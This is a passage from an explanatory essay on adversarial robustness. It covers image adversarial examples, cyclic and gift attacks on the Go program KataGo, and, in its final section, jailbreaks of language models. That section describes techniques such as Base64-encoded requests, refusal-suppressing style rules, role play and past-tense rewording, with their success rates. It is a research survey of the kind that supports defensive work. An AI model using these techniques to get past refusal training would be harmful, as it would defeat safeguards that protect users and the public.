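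The formula can be far off for individual images. When noise was added to one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network's "miniature poodle" errors implied that an error of this kind would lie at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an error in a different class at only 0.024.

The formula requires a roughly flat boundary, but it allows the network's scores to change nonlinearly between the input and the boundary. It is therefore compatible with the evidence against Goodfellow's linear explanation.

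Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum, and the five networks they tested were already close to it. Making such a network much more robust around noisy images would therefore require reducing μ.

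The theorem covers only noisy starting images. For clean images, the link is only an observed pattern, and it has at least one exception. Mądry's network for handwritten digits became more resistant to small perturbations without getting better at handling noise.

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack provides a simple test of defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had only obstructed gradient attacks, and none improved accuracy in noise. Testing these defences on images with added random noise could have revealed the problem without an adaptive attack.

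### Patterns that predict well but that people cannot see

Training a network on noisy images does not eliminate its errors on new ones. Ford and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network this way, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but 77.5% on new images with the same kind of noise.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for a cause in the data. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the subject looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, and f scaled to have an average of zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

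$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including features people can't see. An attacker can reverse a non-robust feature with a change too faint for people to notice.

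To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for both. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label, then trained a new network on the adjusted images without attacks. For comparison, they repeated the procedure using the features of a network trained without attacks. The last two columns give accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks.

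| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks up to 0.25 | Attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

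Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile network. But the network trained on the rebuilt images was still less resistant than the robust network, especially to the stronger attack.

In their other experiment, they gave each image a new label and added a small perturbation to make an ordinary network predict that label. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet pictures. A picture of a cat might now carry the label "dog" and an invisible pattern that the network associated with dogs. They then trained a fresh network on only these pictures, which look mislabelled to people, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The ImageNet test used nine broad classes.

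| Labels on the training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each labelled as the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. The network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Every cat in its training set had the same wrong label, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would have misclassified nearly every cat in the test. The invisible patterns must have carried information that also holds for unaltered photographs.

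The result with random labels is weaker evidence, because an attack can add a faint trace of a visible feature along with the invisible ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. They can't explain the result in the last row, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

Shared features would also explain why attacks transfer. If two networks learn the same faint pattern from similar data, reversing it fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed images with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

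### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers can also exploit errors that carry no such information. Nakkiran trained a target network f and ten others of the same design, then searched for a perturbed image that f would assign to a chosen wrong class while the others still gave the right answer:

$$\min_{x'\in S(x)}\; L(f,x',y_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

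This attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about as often as projected gradient descent. But only 0.8% of its images fooled a newly trained network into the same answer, compared with 52.1% for projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on images from projected gradient descent classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on images from this attack.

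Nakkiran also built a task in which every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with faint pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple rule resists any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A standard network trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The images contain no hidden patterns for the network to use, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

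A network may remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs even after training on a million correctly labeled examples. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and other researchers trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, so its average error was too small to measure. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that cut through one sphere or the other along most of its axes. The network therefore misclassified some points on the same spheres that the training data came from, which made its worst-case error 1.

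Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted Nakkiran's results in *Discussion and Author Responses*, and wrote that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that fixing bugs would not be enough, because a network without bugs would still learn fragile patterns that help it predict. Nakkiran's images also support their account of transfer, since the images from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks.

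Later work has refined both categories. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can recognise, rather than to separate quirks of a dataset. If that is right, an attack on a dog detector might imitate tiny fragments of real dogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps Nakkiran's distinction and describes "adversarial bugs" as blind spots specific to one set of trained parameters.

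### Is this just failure under distribution shift?

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, in one of the comments that Engstrom and colleagues answered, thought the discovery was less new than it looked. Researchers who study distribution shift had long accepted that networks rely on superficial correlations, which help on the training distribution and fail elsewhere. Gilmer and Hendrycks saw adversarial examples as the worst case of the same weakness. They pointed to an experiment in which a network received only the finest detail of ImageNet photographs. The filtered pictures looked plain grey to people, but the network still classified half of them correctly. Gilmer and Hendrycks wanted researchers to spend less effort on small gradient perturbations and more on the many other ways networks fail.

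Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations cover only a tiny part of what a network should withstand, and they welcomed the grey pictures as another example of networks learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. They still defended their claim as new, on the narrower ground that most researchers had treated fragility in noise as a defect that better models would gradually lose. If fragile features do predict the label, better models should keep using them.

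This reply seems right, and it also shows a difference that Gilmer and Hendrycks's comparison overlooks. A network that recognises stingrays partly by the water around them will fail when one lies on a shore, even if nobody is attacking it. A network that relies on a faint texture that reliably marks stingrays may keep recognising them in every natural photograph until an attacker reverses that texture. Both networks rely on something other than the animal's shape, but an engineer could find the first problem by collecting more varied photographs, which might never reveal the second.

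### How many images does a network call a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, considered all possible images that a network would confidently assign to a class, including ones that no camera would ever take. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

$$M_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

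where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. To sample from the set, they started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels in the direction that raised this probability until it passed 0.9. They collected up to a million such images for a class.

They then asked in how many directions the samples varied. The eigenvalues λ_j of the samples' covariance matrix give the amount of variation along each of D perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio turns these into an effective number of dimensions:

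$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, so a direction with little variation adds little to the ratio.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for the natural photographs in a class. A different measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was wider on ImageNet, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for the photographs.

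CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a written description, gave similar results. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" filled most of the available dimensions, as did those it matched to a string of random letters. Samples from both sets looked like noise.

A set that spreads in so many directions leaves few places far away from it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. Each pixel value of two random points differs with a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, a random image cannot avoid this difference. In the other d directions, it has to cover only the distance that remains outside the ellipsoid, whose typical radius is R. The expected squared distance is therefore about

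$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2$$

With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. In their simulation, which includes the second term, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

That is a large drop, but not large enough to explain small-perturbation attacks, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared length of only about 3. The toy model shows why the set gets closer as dimensions increase, but some other property of real networks must bring it close enough for an invisible change to reach it.

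A million images of pure random noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, close to the 3,060 found for an ordinary network. The noise falls slightly short of the full 3,072 because the sample is finite. For images the size of ImageNet's, the same calculation gives about 131,000. An ordinary network's samples are thus about as spread out as the noise that the search started from, presumably because the search hardly had to change the noise before the network became 90% sure of a cat. This supports the claim that a confident "cat" lies next to almost any image, but it also means that the participation ratio partly measures how far the search had to move, rather than the shape of the whole set.

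The comparison with people is also slightly inexact. People confidently recognise cats in grainy, tinted and badly cropped pictures, so the set of images they would accept has more dimensions than the photographs in a dataset. The gap between people and networks is probably smaller than 10 dimensions against 3,060, though the samples that look like pure noise show that a gap exists.

### Eighteen networks and one correlation

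If excess dimensions cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have fewer excess dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to move farther from random noise to reach them. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. A smaller comparison of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

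In the most robust networks, a few samples began to look like their class. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, the classes for which its participation ratio was between 80 and 140. Adversarially trained networks also seem to share more of people's weak points. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo attacked such networks with ℓ₂ changes of length up to 30, which is fairly large given that two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The altered images also changed the answers of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect on people.

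If the sets had stayed equally large as robustness rose, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. But the correlation can't show that fewer dimensions cause robustness. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes, so it may push the boundary of "cat" away from both other images and noise. That would raise robust accuracy and lower the participation ratio without either causing the other. The distance result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that moves farther from random noise will usually produce samples that vary less like noise.

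One of the networks also fits the theory rather poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the ratio for frogs was almost as high as for an undefended network. Evidently, a network can become considerably more robust before this measure falls very far. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing them any attacks, and see whether they became harder to fool. None of the 18 networks was trained with that aim.

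### Whether adversarial training helps under natural shift

The three explanations suggest different remedies, but each gives some support for adversarial training. It reduces errors on noisy images, it discourages non-robust features, and networks trained with it have lower-dimensional sets. If the failures shared one cause, it should also help with weather, blur and unusual settings.

Adversarial training only partly protects networks against corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on random noise both raised average accuracy on corruptions of the kind used in ImageNet-C. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. But both did worse than ordinary training on severe fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast setting for CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. This is probably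 because adversarial training teaches a network to disregard faint differences between pixels, which an attacker can create, and in a low-contrast image every difference is faint.

Their results for an ImageNet network trained on noise show how uneven such gains can be:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
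| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Even the gain on noise was fragile. The noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of images with the most severe random noise, but only 10% after the same images were saved as compressed JPEG files, a change people can hardly see.

Adversarial training looks even less promising for unusual photographs, and it slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that under several natural shifts, accuracy on shifted images rises linearly with accuracy on ordinary test images across a wide range of networks. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not rise with accuracy in this way, since ordinary networks have almost none however accurate they are. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images by several points, so under these shifts one would expect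 it to lower accuracy on shifted images too, unless it also makes the network more accurate on them than the linear trend predicts.

Adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on spurious features, which match the label in most training data but not in general. Mazda Moayeri, Kiarash Banihashem and Soheil Feizi found this in 2022, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts from their result. In a standard example, most water birds in a collection of bird photographs appear against water. A network that has learned to look for water will misclassify a duck in a forest.

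Wang and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, with one core feature that always indicates the right class and one spurious feature that does so with probability ζ. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed its training data to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature did not help predict the class.

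Perturbations under an ℓ₂ limit generally failed to help and often did harm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, perturbations improved the second classifier over a wide range of conditions when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable. When the spurious feature was very reliable, they helped if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one, and did harm if it separated them less clearly.

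A rough calculation shows why. Let the two features have average sizes μ₁ and μ₂, with equal random variation. The core feature's average link with the label is then μ₁, and the spurious feature's is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because it sometimes points the wrong way. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε subtracts ε from both, so the weaker link loses a larger share:

| Case | Core link | Spurious link | Core share lost at ε = 0.2 | Spurious share lost |
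|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 2, ζ = 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 20% |
| μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2, ζ = 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 20% | 11% |

The new classifier moves towards the core feature in the first case and towards the spurious feature in the second. An ℓ₂ attack most strongly perturbs the feature that the classifier weights most, so it does not weaken the weaker link in the same way.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. It is hard to measure how clearly "water" and "duck" separate the classes inside a deep network, so an engineer cannot yet use the group's conditions to determine which case applies. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a practical benefit for bird recordings. An operator who wants to know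 whether a robust network will cope with a new phone's yellow tint still has to test it on yellow photographs.

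## 2022 to 2026: Superhuman Go programs beaten by strange play

Programs that play the board game Go are far better than people, and since 2022 researchers have attacked them to test whether a system that becomes good enough on average also stops failing in the worst case. If so, engineers could make AI systems secure just by making them better. Image classifiers are a poor test of this because few are consistently better than people. Every image network described so far makes mistakes on ordinary photographs too, so its failures under attack might be a sign of immaturity.

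### Why Go should favour the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs plausible moves and each player's estimated chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and likely replies, and runs the network on the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches for each move. KataGo uses this search to play against itself, which is called self-play, and Wu trains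 the network to predict the stronger moves that the search finds. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect a top Go program to be hard to attack. The program plays far better than any human, and the attacker can only make legal moves, a much narrower choice than editing pixels. Because Go is already a contest, the program should not have to sacrifice ordinary skill to resist hostile opponents, whereas image networks do have to make that sacrifice. The rules also decide who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack was fair.

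Self-play even resembles adversarial training, since the opponent is always trying to win. Write W(α, v) for the probability that an opponent α beats a program v, with the two sides alternating colours. The worst case for v is

$$\max_{\alpha} W(\alpha,v)$$

If v were unbeatable, no opponent α could win more than half its games against it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to such a program. Nobody can try every possible α, but any opponent that wins more than half its games against v proves that v is not unbeatable.

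### A robot that wins lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated humanoid robots. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what an agent observes. An attacker trains an adversarial policy to make a particular opponent play badly. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner's policy came from at least 680 million steps of self-play. Gleave and colleagues froze it so that it stopped learning, then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

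The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one, without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The runner was reacting to the blocker's strange posture. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, this "masked" runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it did much worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games.

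But strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The runner could handle most unfamiliar opponents, much as an image network handles most random noise, but training the blocker produced a posture that the runner could not handle.

Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its way, so the defence may have removed the original weakness. These robots were clumsier than people, so it remained unclear whether a highly skilled program would fail in the same way.

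### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tried the method on KataGo. They could run its network on any position but did not use its parameters. Their adversary began with a random network and learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. To predict KataGo's replies during search, the adversary queried KataGo's network rather than its own. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

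The first adversary won almost on a technicality. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which let the adversary end the game. Human players would normally remove those stones as dead, but under the computer rules in force, KataGo got no points for territory that contained them. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

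They trained another adversary against the corrected program, and its method is much harder to dismiss. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones form a ring, known as a cyclic group, with enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

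This cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the level of the best human players. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by becoming a better player than KataGo, even though training it took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played. Those win rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. A human can adapt the method to a new opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including with a nine-stone handicap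 in the bot's favour. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Other people have since used the method to beat several more programs, including the closed-source program FineArt.

Wu attributes the weakness to rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail when a group forms a loop. For example, a group is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls two of the four points diagonal to it, but in a loop, two eyes that look false by this test can both be real. Loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network has had little training on the exception.

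### Three defences

Wu began adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a position with the cyclic attack already under way, and the share later grew to a few in a thousand. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended network, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken. It won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy.

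Researchers also found a new kind of attack, the gift attack, which exploits Go's superko rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a place where it would normally capture one back, but superko prohibits the recapture. The exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although the network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. The network had not learned to look ahead to the rule's effects, probably because the rule seldom changes which move is best.

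Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. For the final test, the researchers took a version of Wang's adversary from before it had learned the cyclic attack and trained it against the final KataGo. It still learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that KataGo.

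Their last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Such a network might evaluate a group piece by piece and fail to detect that it forms a ring. A vision transformer can combine information from all points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of games even when the transformer used twice that many visits. Wang's original adversary, with no further training, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

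Convolution is therefore not the sole cause, though it may contribute. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network to 23.91% for the mixed one. No one trained an adversary against the mixed network, so 23.91% may understate its vulnerability, as the 0% for KataGo's first defence did.

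Ju's experiment also suggests that the scarcity of rings in the training data matters more than whether the data came from self-play. With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely cause of the vulnerability, because a program that plays only itself may never explore certain positions. But both of Ju's 19-by-19 networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable.

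### What the defended programs learned

The defended programs evidently learned to beat particular attacks without learning to handle rings in general. Tseng and colleagues report that the variants of the attack differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human defender. Dunn's image classifier had the same problem with generated digits.

Wu argues that the number of possible cases is part of the problem. Whether a ring survives depends on how many empty points touch each group, which of those points the groups share, the size of their eyes, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Just twelve such properties with two possible values each would give 4,096 kinds of ring fight, of which nine rounds of training might cover nine. A human who understands why the ring is in danger can handle most of the rest, but the network seems to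 need examples of each.

On this view, the failure of nine rounds doesn't show that nine hundred would fail. Tseng and colleagues themselves think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times what it took to train KataGo to resist them. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in the adversary's win rate took more computing power against a network that had trained on attack positions, so such training may eventually make attacks impractical.

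Tseng and colleagues describe the programs as failing to represent cyclic shapes at all, which may be too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few components in one late layer responded very differently, and training on attack positions altered the same components. The network's later layers may therefore contain some information about the ring, even when the program misjudges the position.

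### Queries and search

One objection is that these attacks need an enormous number of queries. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, nearly all of it spent playing KataGo or learning from those games. An online service could notice an opponent who plays that many games, or limit the number of games per player.

Such limits don't help if the attacker can practise on a private copy of a similar program. The adversary's creators had to train it only once, and Pelrine needed only the game records. Methods that need fewer resources to find weaknesses are also appearing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a game-playing policy errs, without training an attacker.

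The defender could instead keep learning while in use, so that the attacker couldn't practise on a fixed target. But as Gleave and colleagues point out, developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that later training doesn't introduce new faults. The attacker can then adapt to a model that no longer changes.

The attacks also weaken as the victim searches more. The table shows how often various attacks won and identifies KataGo's networks by date.

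| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | The same | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| The same | The same | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more of them | Later cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
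| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

More search did little to protect the undefended network. Increasing it about 2,400-fold lowered the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points, and at ten million visits each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last two figures for that network come from 50 games each, so the attacker's true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%.

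Search helped much more after adversarial training. The new attack on the nine-round network almost stopped working when the victim's visits rose from 512 to 4,096. Perhaps the trained network detected the danger a few moves earlier, so that a moderate search could find an escape. But the ninth-round adversary, which had much more training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. An operator who had tested only the new attack would have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits were enough.

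These results refute the strong form of the hope, that a system far better than people will have no simple, repeatable failures. They bear less on a weaker form, that failures become harder to find as average skill rises. The weaker form has some support, because search raises skill and lowered every attacker's win rate in the table. But nobody has trained a series of Go programs that differ only in skill and measured how much effort it takes to beat each one.

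### Later work, 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues suggested training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods in a fighting game, league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO repeatedly trains a new strategy to beat a mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the population. Both methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against every one of them, and human players beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and timing low kicks. These consistent losses suggest that the players were further from perfect play than an attacker's win rate just above one half would indicate.

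Outside purely competitive games, even finding an informative attack is difficult. In the cooperative tasks of *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a plain adversary reduced every partner's score to zero by refusing to collect any coins, which revealed nothing about the partner. A method that ruled out such sabotage found a real flaw in one agent, which had learned to expect others to pass it clockwise. When its partner did otherwise, each waited for the other to move.

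Wu said in the 2026 interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because of the added examples. Wu still considers the problem unsolved, since some unusual combination of a large ring and the groups around it will always be missing from the training data. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the game analysis company AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play at about the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Tseng's transformer was slower to train and weaker than a convolutional network given the same computing budget, so the new design is an advance in average skill. Measuring its worst case would require training a new adversary against it, because every defended version of KataGo looked safe against the old ones.

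## 2023 to 2026: Language models and prompts unlike their safety training

KataGo misjudges rings of stones because they were rare in its training games. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can fail even on kinds of text that were common in their training, because developers train them in stages that cover different material. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text in many languages, styles and formats. Developers then use a much smaller and narrower set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Safety training, the part that teaches refusal, has focused on English.

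A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker needs one harmful prompt that the model can understand and answer but does not reliably refuse. Pretraining expands the set of harmful prompts that a model can answer, mostly without anyone planning it, while the set that it reliably refuses grows only as far as safety training generalises. A prompt can therefore be rare in safety training and still be ordinary text.

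### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation, where a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but safety training probably includes no harmful requests written in it, so a model may decode such a request and answer it.

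Safety training can also fail because of competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, Wei and colleagues added harmless-looking style rules to prompts that prevented the model from using the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25% of harmful requests under these rules and with none when the rules were inverted.

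Mismatched generalisation is part of the threat from unusual inputs because the model fails where its safety training had few or no examples. Competing objectives fits less well, because the harmful request can be in plain English and Wei and colleagues trace the failure to what the training rewards, which more data would not fully correct. But the distinction is not sharp. The most successful role-play attack worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. More examples can evidently stop some attacks that exploit competing objectives too, and a long list of odd rules is itself an unusual prompt.

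Jailbreaks also cause a different kind of error from the image attacks. An image attack makes a classifier misidentify its input, such as by labeling a 3 as an 8, while a jailbroken model usually interprets the request correctly but answers it when it should refuse.

### Encodings and tense

Wei and colleagues used 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Base64 attacks succeeded on 34% of them with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not read the text. Combining several techniques of both kinds raised the rate with GPT-4 to 94%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model.

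Those models are long out of date, but attacks on smaller open models still depend on whether the model can decode the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested encoded requests on models released in 2024. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64, so the attack could not work on it. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could, and they gave noticeably harmful answers to about 21% and 18% of 150 requests.

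A prompt can look ordinary and still be unlike a model's safety training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the reworded ones. For 88% of the requests, at least one of 20 different rewordings worked. If each rewording had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of the 20 would almost always have worked, so some requests were much harder to get past the model than others.

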